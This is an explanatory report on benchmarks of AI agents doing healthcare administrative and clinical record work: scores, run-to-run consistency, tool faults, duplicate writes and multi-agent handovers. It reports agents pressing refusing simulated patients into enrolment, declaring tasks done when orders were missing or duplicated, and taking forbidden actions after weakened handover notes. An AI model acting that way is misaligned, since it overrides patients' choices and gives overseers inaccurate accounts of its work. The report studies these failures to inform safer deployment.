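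Chen and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and harness, running every task three times with each. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, did best, with a pass@1 of 28.0% (95% interval about 20% to 37%). The average over all 30 was about 13%. The best agent varied with the type of work. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness led on prior authorization with 29.3%, but succeeded in only one of its 75 care management runs. Scores were much lower when two agents had to deal with each other, or when one agent had to handle a whole queue of cases in a single session.

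The harness also affected scores in this test, even though agents didn't have to navigate a screen. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 3.1% in the DeepAgents harness and 15.6% in another. In DeepAgents, one badly formed tool call could end the whole run.

Opus 4.6 had the highest pass^3 of any agent, passing 18.7% of tasks in all three runs. If its chance of success had been 28% on every run of every task, it would have passed only about 2% of tasks (0.28³) in all three runs. The real figure is much higher because some tasks were harder for it than others. The published scores imply that it passed 14 of the 75 tasks in all three runs, 15 in one or two, and 46 in none. The 14 tasks it always passed accounted for 42 of its 63 successful runs.

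The pattern differs sharply between kinds of work:

| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | Passed all three runs | Passed one or two | Passed none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization (25 tasks) | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| Utilization management (25 tasks) | 10 | 1 | 14 |
| Care management (25 tasks) | 1 | 11 | 13 |

In utilization management, the agent nearly always got the same result when it repeated a task, so staff could in principle learn which cases to handle themselves. In care management, the agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others on almost half of the tasks, perhaps because so much depends on how the conversation with the patient unfolds. A nurse could therefore predict little about the next run from one success.

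The ranking of agents is less certain than the general level of the scores. A run passes only if it meets both software checks and the criteria applied by a language model judge, originally a Claude model. When Chen and colleagues rejudged three agents with GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, Opus 4.6 fell from 28.0% to 21.8% while GPT-5.5 stayed at 20.9%, so the agents still failed most of the time. However, a health care worker who checked nine of the Opus runs agreed with the Claude judge on 66 of 69 decisions.

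### Mistaken judgments and unfinished work

Chen and colleagues sorted all 5,886 failed runs by cause. Errors in clinical reasoning were the largest group, at 35.4%. In these runs, the agent typically had the relevant evidence but drew the wrong medical or procedural conclusion. In another 23.3%, the agent never took an action that the case required, such as the final submission. It got stuck, gave up or closed the case early in 15.6%, and nearly half of those runs reached the 30-minute time limit. Misreading the text of a policy accounted for 13.2%, misuse of tools for 10.7%, and faults in the test software for 1.0%.

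Invented facts caused only 0.8% of the failures. Checking an agent's submission for false statements would therefore miss most failures, since an accurate file can still lead to the wrong decision or never reach the payer. These shares combine the failures of all 30 agents, and the weaker agents contributed more of them, so a hospital considering one of the stronger agents would probably see a somewhat different mix.

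In 337 of the failed runs, the agent pressed a simulated patient into agreeing to a care program after the patient had refused. It kept rewording the offer and widening what the program would cover until the patient said yes. Chen and colleagues call this illegitimate consent, because the handbook's approach puts the patient's own choice first. It made up 5.7% of all failures and about 15% of all runs in care management, the only area where it could happen. A test that checked only whether the patient had enrolled would have counted these runs as successes, as would a dashboard that tracks enrollment.

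### Tests with higher scores

Older tests of agents in health records produced much higher scores. MedAgentBench, from Stanford, has 300 tasks written by physicians, such as retrieving a patient's data or ordering a test. The agent works through FHIR on 100 patient profiles containing 785,000 records. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025) gives the best initial score as 69.67%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, with GPT-4o at 64%. In MedAgentBench v2, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, GPT-4.1 reportedly scored 91% after changes to the agent's design. Kameron Black, who worked on both studies, told Stanford HAI that the improvement in newer models was surprising, especially once the team accounted for error patterns from the first study.

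Most of those tasks consist of one step, as Liu and colleagues point out, and an agent can get credit for intending the right action without carrying it out. Their own PhysicianBench also uses FHIR, but its tasks take 27 tool calls on average and come from real cases in which a primary care doctor consulted a specialist. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with the 46% already mentioned, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 32%. About half of the failed checkpoints, averaged over the 12 models, were failures of clinical reasoning. When agents failed to carry out an action, they had usually written the right order in their note but never placed it, so anyone who read only the note would think it had been placed.

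PhysicianBench tests doctors' decisions, so its results are more relevant to work in the record than to insurance. Two other simulations cover the front desk. *H-AdminSim* (Lee, Son and Choi, 2026) simulates first visits to outpatient clinics, with one agent playing the patient and another playing the receptionist, who asks about symptoms, chooses a department and books a doctor. Lee and colleagues tested three small, inexpensive models, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in simulated hospitals of three sizes. With a scheduling tool, the agents handled between 93.3% and 99.9% of bookings, changes and cancellations correctly. Their success rates for intake were lower, between 57.0% and 88.9%.

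Most intake errors by Gemini and GPT-5 Nano involved choosing the wrong department. A patient with joint pain and a fever, for example, could belong in more than one, and the agents did better when patients arrived with a diagnosis. About 70% of GPT-5 Mini's errors were incomplete conversations, mainly because the simulated patient never gave its personal details. The same model played both the patient and the receptionist, so GPT-5 Mini's score partly reflects how well it plays a patient.

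*Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) presents CareConnect, a booking assistant that runs on GPT-4o. CareConnect passed 624 (91.8%) of the 680 scenarios its developers generated. Only 290 scenarios involve ordinary bookings, changes and cancellations, and it passed 260 of those. Another 130 are requests for information, such as where to park, and 110 are awkward cases, such as a request for a date in the past. The remaining 150 test safety, for instance whether CareConnect recognizes an emergency or declines to give medical advice. Fixed rules intercept many of the messages in these safety tests before they reach the language model.

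In 21 of the 56 failures, the patient made requests that could not be met together, such as a particular doctor on a day when that doctor had no openings. In 18, the conversation ran past six turns and the agent lost track of what the patient had asked for. Eleven involved unclear dates, such as "next Friday" said on a Thursday. Hasan and colleagues report that software checks caught every faulty tool call before it could change the database, so these failures would have wasted patients' time without creating wrong appointments.

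### Why the scores range so widely

| Test | Work | How the agent acts | Best score on a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHI-Bench | Authorization, payer review, care management | 87 tools and a handbook | 28.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| HealthAdminBench | Authorization, appeals, equipment orders | Screenshots | 36.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| PhysicianBench | Doctors' work in the record | FHIR tools | 46.3% (GPT-5.5) |
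| MedAgentBench, first version | Short tasks in the record | FHIR | 69.7% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2) |
| H-AdminSim, intake | Questions and choice of department | Conversation | 88.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| CareConnect | Booking and information | Eight tools | 91.8% (GPT-4o) |
| H-AdminSim, scheduling | Booking, changes, cancellations | Scheduling tools | 99.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

The models in the table rank in nearly the reverse of the order one would expect from their age and size. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored higher than the more capable models of 2026.

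One reason completion rates differ between tests is the number of steps an agent must get right. MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench both give agents access to records through FHIR, but a typical task takes one step in MedAgentBench and dozens in PhysicianBench.

Scores also depend on how much of the decision the tools make. Lee and colleagues tested this by having the same models schedule appointments with and without a scheduling tool. The tool searches the calendar and returns the earliest suitable slot, so the model only has to understand what the patient wants. Without it, the model has to read the doctors' schedules and work out the slot itself. Removing the tool cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 99.8% to 37.1% in small hospitals and GPT-5 Nano's from 93.3% to 17.4% in large ones. GPT-5 Mini still scored 99.0% in small hospitals and 75.0% in large ones without the tool. A high booking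 score may therefore reflect conventional software more than the language model, so it cannot predict how the same model would handle an appeal, where no tool can return the right answer.

Success rates also depend on which tasks were chosen. Chen and colleagues kept 75 long, varied tasks from 523 candidates and describe CHI-Bench as a deliberate stress test. Hasan and colleagues wrote scenarios around the eight tools they had built. Neither set is a random sample of a hospital's work. An office with mostly routine requests would probably see a higher success rate than CHI-Bench suggests, and an office whose callers ask for things CareConnect's developers didn't anticipate would see a success rate below 91.8%.

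### Scores for newer models

Several newer generations have replaced the models tested in the first HealthAdminBench results. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 included a chart of new HealthAdminBench results. Steel's leaderboard lists the values as 51.9% for both Mythos 5 and the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, 47.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 45.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

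Anthropic used its own version of the benchmark and warns that its results, including the 51.9%, are not directly comparable with published ones such as the 36.3%. Its agents worked through a browser tool and had a file of instructions for each portal. Each model had a single run, and Opus 4.8 graded the written subtasks, including its own. Sonnet 4.6 gives a rough check on the effect of this setup. It is from the same generation as Opus 4.6 and scored slightly below it on CHI-Bench, yet in Anthropic's test it scored nine points above the 36.3% that Opus 4.6 achieved in the original. Much of the apparent progress therefore probably came from the setup. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 tied, which gives no sign that the newer model was better at this work, although one run on 135 tasks could easily hide a difference of a few points.

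Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next pair of models, published in September, lists two other tests under health care and omits HealthAdminBench. The most recent health care results for agents are in *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author is a different Liu. *HealthAgentBench* tested six agents on 75 tasks in diagnosis, examination of specimens, research and data management. In the October version, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 50.7% each. Some of the tasks involve reading CT scans or very large pathology images, which is not administrative work, so the scores cannot be used to measure how well agents do administrative tasks.

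AutomationBench, a test by the software company Zapier, is a closer parallel from outside health care. It places an agent in a simulated company with 47 apps, several layers of business policy and planted distractions, and counts a task as complete only if every check passes. Anthropic's June system card reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 17.4% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 completed 15.5%. None of these results covers the GPT-6 Astra agents that OpenAI released for payer portals in November, so a hospital considering them would need to ask for scores on tasks like its own.

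### What the simulations leave out

Bedi and colleagues removed several obstacles to test the workflow alone. Their agents never have to enter a code sent to someone's phone, solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block automated visitors) or log in again after a session times out. Any of these can stop an agent in the middle of a form. The simulated portals' layouts and the payers' rules also never change. The date is fixed at February 25, 2026, so the same deadlines and document expirations apply in every run.

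Simulated tests cannot capture all the variation among real offices. *Screen2Bench* (2026), which builds test environments from screen recordings, argues that a predefined set of tasks cannot represent the range of workflows, patients and software settings across institutions. For example, two hospitals may configure Epic differently. CHI-Bench covers only American managed care and uses only text, while real cases may depend on a scanned image or a phone call.

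Most of these omissions make the tests easier than the job. At least one makes HealthAdminBench harder, because agents in its standard harness cannot ask a colleague a question. A new clerk unsure whether a document was recent enough would ask a coworker, but the agent has to guess or stop.

The tests also lack a proper comparison with people. Bedi and colleagues give no success rate for human staff. In CHI-Bench, a person worked through each case to establish the right answer, which shows that the tasks are possible but not how often an experienced nurse or coordinator would pass on a first attempt. Chen and colleagues list a strong human baseline among their future work. Hasan and colleagues compare CareConnect with an 85% success rate for receptionists, but they took that figure from industry sources rather than measuring it on their own scenarios. Clerks also forget to attach documents,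 and some would fail an all-or-nothing test. Until someone gives the same tasks to the people who do this work now, a hospital cannot tell from a score of 36% how much worse than its own staff an agent would be.

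## What happens when a task is repeated or the software fails?

A hospital that uses an agent will give it similar requests thousands of times, through servers that sometimes time out, return old data or mix up patients. Most of the tests described so far ran on software that worked properly. When testers repeated a task, they used scores such as pass^k, which count only whether each attempt passed.

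Two clinical studies from autumn 2026 examined repeated tasks and software failures. One compared what an agent ordered each time it did the same task, and the other made the agent's tools fail on purpose. Both used small models, so most of the evidence about stronger models comes from outside health care.

### Five runs of the same task

Bellibatlu and colleagues took 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, the Stanford benchmark of short tasks in a health record, and ran each one five times with identical inputs. All 50 can require the agent to write something to the record. In some, the agent must record a measurement or make a referral. In others, the right action depends on a lab result, so the agent should order magnesium or potassium only if the patient's level is low, or repeat a test only if the last result is more than a year old.

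The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, each at a temperature of 0.05, which adds little randomness to the output, and at 0.7, which adds more.

The study's broadest measure of whether two orders are the same compares their full content and the server address the agent sent each one to. A narrower measure, clinical content, compares only codes, recorded values, medications and doses. It ignores timestamps and the readable label next to a code, so "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and "Orthopedic surgery referral" match if they have the same code.

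| Number of tasks, out of 50 | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one run placed an order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Some runs placed an order and others did not | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Orders went to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Orders differed but the verdict stayed the same | 3 | 10 | 3 | 22 |

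At the higher temperature, Llama varied its orders in all 43 tasks in which it ordered anything. In 26 of them, it placed an order in some of the five runs but not in others. Ordering nothing is sometimes correct, but the right answer was the same in every run, so at least one run of each task must have been wrong. Across these 26 tasks, the agent placed no order in 72 runs. It declared that it had finished in 61 of those, so nothing would have alerted staff to a missing order.

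The clinical content changed between runs in 28 tasks. The code differed in 23 tasks, a recorded value in 18, the medication in five and the dose in three, with some overlap. In one task, the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. In one run it filed both numbers under the code for systolic pressure (the first number), in another it filed 118 under the code for diastolic pressure (the second), and in a third it filed 77 under the diastolic code. In a magnesium task, the agent requested a gram of the drug in one run and recorded an observation instead in another.

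In 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs failed MedAgentBench's grading, even though the agent's orders differed between runs. Pass^k would be zero for each of these tasks, which is fair, but staff could not tell from that score that the agent might omit the order in one run and enter the wrong code in the next.

Adding runs can only increase the number of tasks that vary at least once, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also report how often two runs of the same task disagree. On average, pairs of runs disagreed 78% of the time for Llama at the higher temperature and 8% of the time for Qwen at the lower one. Other researchers can compare these figures with their own even if they use a different number of runs.

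None of these rates should be applied to the agents that hospitals are now buying. Bellibatlu and colleagues say that their protocol transfers but the rates do not. They tested models with fewer than ten billion parameters, compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card, because a hospital could run such models on its own hardware without sending patient data outside. Average pass rates were 18% to 31%. The agents also had to write raw web requests, which MedAgentBench's second version no longer requires.

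The experiment also provides little evidence about tasks that an agent can do well. No task passed all five runs while its clinical content changed. Two tasks passed every time with different orders, but the orders differed only in the wording of a label. The study therefore shows that weak agents fail inconsistently, but it does not establish whether strong agents' successful runs would also vary in clinical content.

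Setting the temperature to zero may not make a deployed agent give the same answer each time. It did on the researchers' own machine, which handled one request at a time. A shared server processes several requests together, and the mix of requests can change how the server rounds numbers inside the model. When the researchers added other traffic, four of twelve combinations of model, prompt and settings gave more than one answer in 20 attempts. The answers differed in wording, and none of these prompts asked the agent to place an order.

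### Orders that never reach the record

MedAgentBench never carries out the agent's orders. When an agent sends one, the software checks that the text is in a readable format and replies that the order succeeded. The benchmark's developers acknowledge this and explain that restarting the record server after each change would take about 90 seconds. After 1,000 runs in which agents sent 189 requests for services such as referrals, Bellibatlu and colleagues found none of those requests in the record.

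To find out how a real server would respond, the researchers sent the same request to two addresses that the agents had used. The address for service requests accepted it and created the order, but the server's general address rejected it with an error. The benchmark would have returned the same success message for either address.

An error message often prompts an agent to correct a mistake. If the server reports success instead, the agent goes on as if the patient had a referral. Some agents might therefore do better on a real server, where they would see the error and try again. A careful agent that looks for its order after the success message will find nothing, and may reasonably order again.

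The false messages did not inflate this study's pass rates, since none of the 251 passing runs used an address the server would refuse. But a benchmark that leaves the record unchanged cannot show whether an agent would have filled it with duplicates. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks at least return the real server's refusals, because a refused order leaves nothing to clean up.

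### Do stronger models repeat themselves?

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, ten times each on six models. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are larger than Bellibatlu and colleagues' models but no longer current. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The details they entered into those tools varied more, with a similarity of 0.69.

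Agents with the more stable tool sequences got 90.2% of runs right, compared with 61.2% for the others, while variation in the details had no clear relation to success. This may not contradict the concern about changing clinical content, because the two studies measure different things. Yagubyan's measure includes harmless differences, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capital letters. Bellibatlu and colleagues exclude much of that variation and look for changes in codes and doses, where a small difference can change the patient's treatment.

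Yagubyan also found that 60% of divergences between runs began in the first two steps, and suggests comparing those steps with a reference run to catch problems early. This check would be less useful for an agent like Llama at the higher temperature. Its five runs diverged on the first turn in all 50 tasks, so the check would have flagged at least one run of every task.

Newer models still vary in how they carry out a repeated task. Rabanser and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that agents tended to take the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order. The order can matter a great deal in an office, for instance if an agent reads out an appointment before it verifies who is calling.

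In health care, repeated runs of frontier agents in CHI-Bench and PhysicianBench also gave mixed results, but those scores compare outcomes rather than the orders themselves. Bellibatlu and colleagues found no earlier clinical study that compared orders across identical runs, so it is unknown how often a frontier agent would change a patient's order from one run to the next.

### What happens when tools fail

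Deliberately breaking an agent's tools to see how it copes is called fault injection. Zhan and colleagues did this with MedToolFault, which uses MedAgentBench's tasks but carries out the agent's writes, so that an omitted or duplicated order shows up in the record. It has six kinds of fault:

| Fault | What happens | Tests per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changed interface | The server rejects a search term, and its documentation gives the new one | 152 |
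| Temporary failure | A request returns an error but would work if repeated | 255 |
| Old data | A search returns an out-of-date result | 71 |
| Wrong patient | A search returns other patients' records | 104 |
| Conflicting sources | A preliminary result contradicts the final one | 104 |
| Uncertain write | A request to change the record times out | 120 |

Zhan and colleagues tested nine configurations of eight small models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. They first identified the tasks each configuration could complete with working tools, then tested it on the same tasks with faults. Each configuration failed between 32.2% and 67.8% of these fault tests. Because the agents had already completed the tasks without faults, the failures mostly reflect difficulty coping with the faults.

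The researchers also built MedGuard, a layer of software between the agent and its tools. It repeats failed searches, looks up changed search terms, and checks that the results belong to the right patient and are final. On tasks that each configuration could already do, MedGuard raised safe success under faults by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. The largest gain was for Qwen3-8B in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before acting. Over all tasks, the model scored 87.8% in this mode with working tools, 44.8% with faults, and 88.6% with faults and MedGuard.

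In a follow-up with four models by Zhan and colleagues, MedGuard clearly beat a checklist that told agents to verify patients, evidence and writes for three of the models. Under faults, Ministral's success rate rose from 49.0% to 59.9% with the checklist and to 79.4% with MedGuard. The rate for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, went from 70.0% to 69.4% with the checklist and to 92.2% with MedGuard. MedGuard had no clear advantage on a separate set of 100 questions that required only reading records, so its benefit may depend on the task.

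Part of MedGuard's benefit also depends on where a fault occurs. MedGuard makes its own preliminary requests, which can absorb a temporary failure before it reaches the agent. When the researchers made the agent's own request fail, GPT-OSS did slightly worse with MedGuard than without it.

### A timeout after a write

The uncertain write is the most instructive of these faults for administration. Suppose an agent sends a referral to the record and gets no reply. The request may have failed, or it may have succeeded and only the reply was lost. *RetryBench* (2026), a test of how models recover from such timeouts, adds a third possibility, that the request is still in progress. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases.

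| What happened to the referral | If the agent sends it again | If the agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| It failed | One referral | No referral |
| It went through | Two referrals | One referral |
| It is still in progress | Two referrals | One referral, after a delay |

An agent cannot safely decide whether to retry a task without knowing what happened on the first attempt. An agent that never retries will never create a duplicate, but it will leave some patients without a referral. *RetryBench* also notes that counting only successful results can reward a lucky guess.

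Zhan and colleagues tested the first two situations 60 times each. When the write had gone through, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode created 51 duplicates with automatic retries, five without them, and none with MedGuard. Llama and another small model, Phi, created no duplicates even without MedGuard, but this was hardly a success because they did poorly at the tasks overall.

MedGuard avoids duplicates by checking the record before and after the write:

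1. Before the agent's request goes out, MedGuard searches the patient's record for equivalent entries and notes which ones exist.
2. If the request times out, it searches again.
3. If it finds exactly one new entry, it treats the write as complete and does not send it again.
4. If it finds no new entry, it sends the request once more.
5. If it finds several new entries, or the search fails, it leaves the outcome unresolved.

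MedGuard's method works only if nobody else is adding the same kind of entry and a completed write shows up in a search immediately. When Zhan and colleagues temporarily hid a completed write from MedGuard's search, all four models they tested failed all 60 tests, because MedGuard treats a missing entry as a failed write and sends it again. When they had another program add an equivalent entry at the same time, GPT-OSS succeeded in 60 of 120 tests, up from three without MedGuard. In a hospital, where several people and programs may update one chart, neither condition is guaranteed.

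MedGuard also made some agents less safe. In 202 fault tests that required a change to the record, unsafe states fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma but rose from 125 to 174 for Llama and from 22 to 71 for Phi. One likely reason is that MedGuard checks whether a write went through but not whether the agent should have made it, so helping a weak agent complete more writes can lead to more wrong entries.

Zhan and colleagues traced the loss of safe successes to error messages in the tests where MedGuard eliminated one model's unsafe states but also many of its safe successes. The server returned errors describing what was wrong with the model's searches, but MedGuard replaced them with a general notice that verification had failed. The model kept sending the same invalid searches and never made the required changes. A safeguard should pass on the original error, though the researchers have not tested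 a version that does.

### Why checking the record is not always enough

Frontier models often check whether an action went through before they repeat it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on a simulation of six business services, including billing, email and support tickets, with instructions that every action should happen exactly once. When a write succeeded but the reply was lost, frontier models checked before retrying, so they duplicated the write in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models.

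When the request was still in progress, however, the frontier models created duplicates in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing, and sent the request again, as MedGuard does when it cannot detect a completed write. In a third kind of fault, the network delivered a request twice while the agent received an ordinary success message, which produced duplicates in 74% of runs.

Li proves that better checking alone cannot solve the problem of requests still in progress. Suppose a request times out. In one case it has failed for good, and in the other it will take effect after a further delay, δ. An agent that always completes the task in the first case must resend the request within some time T. But until the original request takes effect, every search gives the same result in both cases, so the agent also resends in the second case and the request takes effect twice. The proof holds whenever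 δ is longer than T + λ, where λ is the lag before a change appears in a search.

If the service guarantees that every request will finish or fail within Δ, the agent can wait until t₀ + Δ + λ and then check the outcome. Few services publish such a limit. In Li's tests with delays of up to two hours, waiting even an hour per run worked less well than changing how the service handles requests.

The change is to accept idempotency keys, which are labels that the agent attaches to a request and reuses if it sends the request again. The service carries out only one request per key and returns the original result for any repeat, so retrying is safe in all three situations. When Li made every service accept keys, agents attached them in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off their first attempt or changed it when they retried.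 When software attached the keys automatically, the share of runs with every action done exactly once rose to 99%.

These results help explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled failing tools well. The researchers made 20% of operations fail with tool, connection or login errors, and an agent can recover from many of these by trying again. Li's tests show that a model can recover well from visible errors and still duplicate a request whose outcome it cannot see.

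A hospital's protection against repeated requests therefore depends heavily on the systems that receive them. A computer-use agent that clicks "submit" on a payer's portal usually has no place to enter a key, so it relies on the portal to detect a repeat. Faxes are probably worse. The closest parallel in Li's simulation is email, which accepted no key in the original setup, could not be unsent, and took two minutes to appear in a search of sent messages.

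Preventing duplicate requests does not establish whether the original request went through. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested a system that suppressed duplicates but did not look up the outcome of an interrupted action after a crash. It created no duplicates in 100 trials, but the outcome remained unknown in all 100. With the lookup turned on, the system resolved every case. An office needs both protections because staff still have to follow up on a prior authorization that may not have reached the payer.

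Staff cannot rely on the agent to report duplicates. In 90% of the runs in which Li's agents created a duplicate, they reported the task as completed. To find out how often this happens, a hospital has to count the entries in the receiving system.

### The wrong patient's record

An agent can also do its task accurately, with every tool working, but put the result in the wrong chart. In *Clinical Agents Don’t Care*, Klang and colleagues tested whether agents notice signs of this error, using emergency department records from MIMIC-IV, a public database of real hospital visits. Agents had to copy diagnosis codes from the top of each visit record into the patient's chart. If they were unsure, they could enter "UNKNOWN" or leave the code out.

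Each agent received ten records from one patient. In the first version, all ten were correct. In each of the others, the researchers replaced one record's whole header with another patient's, changed one digit of its medical record number, or changed the patient's age on it. Six models made 1.2 million tool calls across these tests.

GPT-4.1 marked the swapped header as unknown in 17.4% of runs and never caught the changed digit or age. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano caught 4.4% of swapped headers and less than 1% of the subtler changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, though it gave no response in 12.6% of cases. A missing response might keep a code out of the wrong chart by accident, but no one would learn from it that two patients' records had been mixed up.

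These models are older than those now sold to hospitals, and newer ones may well do better. Copying codes is also a narrow task that gives an agent little reason to check the record. But the failure would be hard to spot in practice, because the codes were copied correctly and someone who checked only whether each one matched its source would find no error. In prior authorization, the same kind of mistake could send one patient's notes to another patient's insurer.

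*Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, a systematic review that discusses these results, recommends using fixed software rules to check patient identifiers before an agent acts. A rule that compares two record numbers digit by digit will catch a single changed digit every time, which no model in the study came close to doing. It would not catch a scanned letter filed under the wrong patient's number, because a person or a program would have to read the letter to find that it describes someone else.

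## Does dividing work among several agents make it more reliable?

In most of the tests described so far, one agent handled the whole task. Developers can instead build a multi-agent system, in which several agents divide the work, often under a coordinating agent called an orchestrator. This helps a great deal when the pieces are unrelated, such as eighty separate requests that arrive together. When one agent has to build on another's work, the evidence that dividing the work helps is much weaker, and in some tests multi-agent systems did worse than a single agent.

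### Three ways to divide the work

In one design, an orchestrator sends each task to a specialist worker and combines the answers. Each worker reads only the material for its task and has only the tools it needs, so there is less to confuse it and less damage it can do. But the orchestrator may send a task to the wrong worker or combine the answers badly. Polaris, a system that phones patients, uses a variant in which specialist models support the main model during the call.

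In a chain, each agent completes one stage and passes its result to the next. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* (Zaitseva, Ochotnicky and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of two agents for taking medical histories. The first questions the patient in the waiting room and fills in a structured record, and the second turns that record into medical language for the doctor. In 87 of 100 simulated cases, the history fully matched the reference version. There were 58 errors in individual fields, 28 of medium severity and none of high severity. Developers can test each agent separately, but the second agent has no contact with the patient, so it cannot recover a symptom that the first one left out.

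Agents can also represent different organizations, such as a provider's agent that files an authorization request and a payer's agent that reviews it. Each can access only its own side's records, which protects confidential data and gives the payer a chance to catch the provider's mistakes. But a case can stall between them because neither agent is responsible for getting the patient an answer.

### Eighty tasks at once

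The strongest evidence for dividing work comes from *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Mount Sinai, a New York health system. The researchers varied the number of tasks that arrived together. In one arrangement, a single agent received the whole batch and could use every tool. In the other, an orchestrator sent each task to a separate worker with one tool. The batches mixed three kinds of small task: finding abstracts in a database of cancer research, copying details from a hospital discharge note, and calculating a drug dose. Every task had one correct answer, and software checked for an exact match.

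With five tasks in a batch, the orchestrated agents got 90.6% right and the single agent got 73.1%. With eighty tasks, the orchestrated agents fell to 65.3% and the single agent to 16.6%. These are averages over four small or older models. On two of them, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B, several large single-agent batches returned no usable answer, so the average gap partly reflects how weak those models are. The comparison is cleaner for GPT-4.1-mini, which fell from 96% to 33.9% working alone but never dropped below 91.4% with an orchestrator.

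Klang and colleagues think that isolation helps because each worker reads only what matters for one decision, so a dose calculation does not compete with 79 other requests for the model's attention. Isolation also saves tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. With GPT-4.1-mini, the orchestrated design used roughly 750 tokens per task in batches of both five and eighty tasks. The single agent used about 5,000 per task in the small batch and 49,000 in the large one, probably because it had to reread a growing history on every turn. Its total for the eighty tasks was 3.9 million tokens, 65 times the orchestrated design's total. On five tasks, however, the orchestrated design took three times as long as the single agent, so it is worth using only for larger workloads.

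The orchestrated agents also did worse in larger batches, even though a worker's task is no harder in a batch of eighty than in a batch of five. Some of the errors may have come from the orchestrator, which still had to handle the whole list and merge all the answers.

An ordinary program could do the orchestrator's job in this experiment by starting a fresh session of the same agent for each task. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, argue that the second agent is incidental because a single agent gets the same benefit by clearing its context between unrelated tasks. The Mount Sinai result is therefore better evidence for keeping tasks separate than for having agents cooperate.

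A test with stronger models and real administrative work supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues gave CHI-Bench's agents all 25 cases of one kind in a single session and told them to finish every case, in any order. The table compares the results with those for one case per session.

| Share of cases passed | GPT-5.5, one case | GPT-5.5, 25 cases | Claude Opus 4.7, one case | Claude Opus 4.7, 25 cases |
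|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 29.3% | 8.0% | 24.0% | 8.0% |
| Utilization management | 32.0% | 2.7% | 17.3% | 1.3% |
| Care management | 1.3% | 0.0% | 32.0% | 2.7% |

The average pass rate across both agents and all three kinds of work fell from about 23% to 3.8%. Even the 8% for prior authorization overstates the agents' ability, because neither submitted any requests. In five of those 25 cases, the agent should gather more evidence before filing, so the passes probably came from cases in which not submitting was correct.

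The agents opened case after case, saved partial work and rarely finished. In the runs that Chen and colleagues inspected, a median of 21 cases were open at once. A larger memory did not help. GPT-5.5 ran out of room and had to condense its history four to six times in each prior authorization session. Opus 4.7 never had to, but finished about as few cases. A hospital could avoid much of this problem by using a harness that gives agents one case at a time.

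### What gets lost at a handover

Dividing a single case among agents is riskier than dividing a queue of cases, because agents working on the same case depend on one another's notes. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested whether a reason to stop is preserved in the handover. In their simulated office tasks, a reviewing agent correctly found that a request could not go ahead, for instance because an approval was missing. The model then wrote a handover note, and another agent chose an action from the note without seeing the full policy.

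When the note included the reviewer's full finding, the last agent never took the forbidden action. When the note left the approval for someone later in the process to resolve, the requirement was no longer presented as binding in 76.7% of cases, and the agent took the forbidden action in 60.8%. After a series of summaries, the requirement was no longer presented as binding in 97.2% of cases, and the agent took the forbidden action in 31.9%. The note often still mentioned the missing approval, but as a formality.

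The same thing could happen to the outdated evaluation in HealthAdminBench's tube-feeding task. "The doctor must see the patient before we order the pump" might become "the evaluation on file dates from April". The second sentence is true, but an agent that reads only that may not stop when it should.

Sun and colleagues took 64 handover notes, most of them damaged, and restored four facts: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the last agent to check for authorization worked almost as well, reducing them to 1.6%, but it left the damaged note unchanged for the next reader.

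These rates are probably higher than an office would see. The researchers prompted for the kinds of note that might weaken a requirement, so the figures do not show how often agents write such notes unprompted. They also told the last agent to treat only an explicit block as an obstacle. The repair is still useful because making those four facts required fields in every handover takes little effort.

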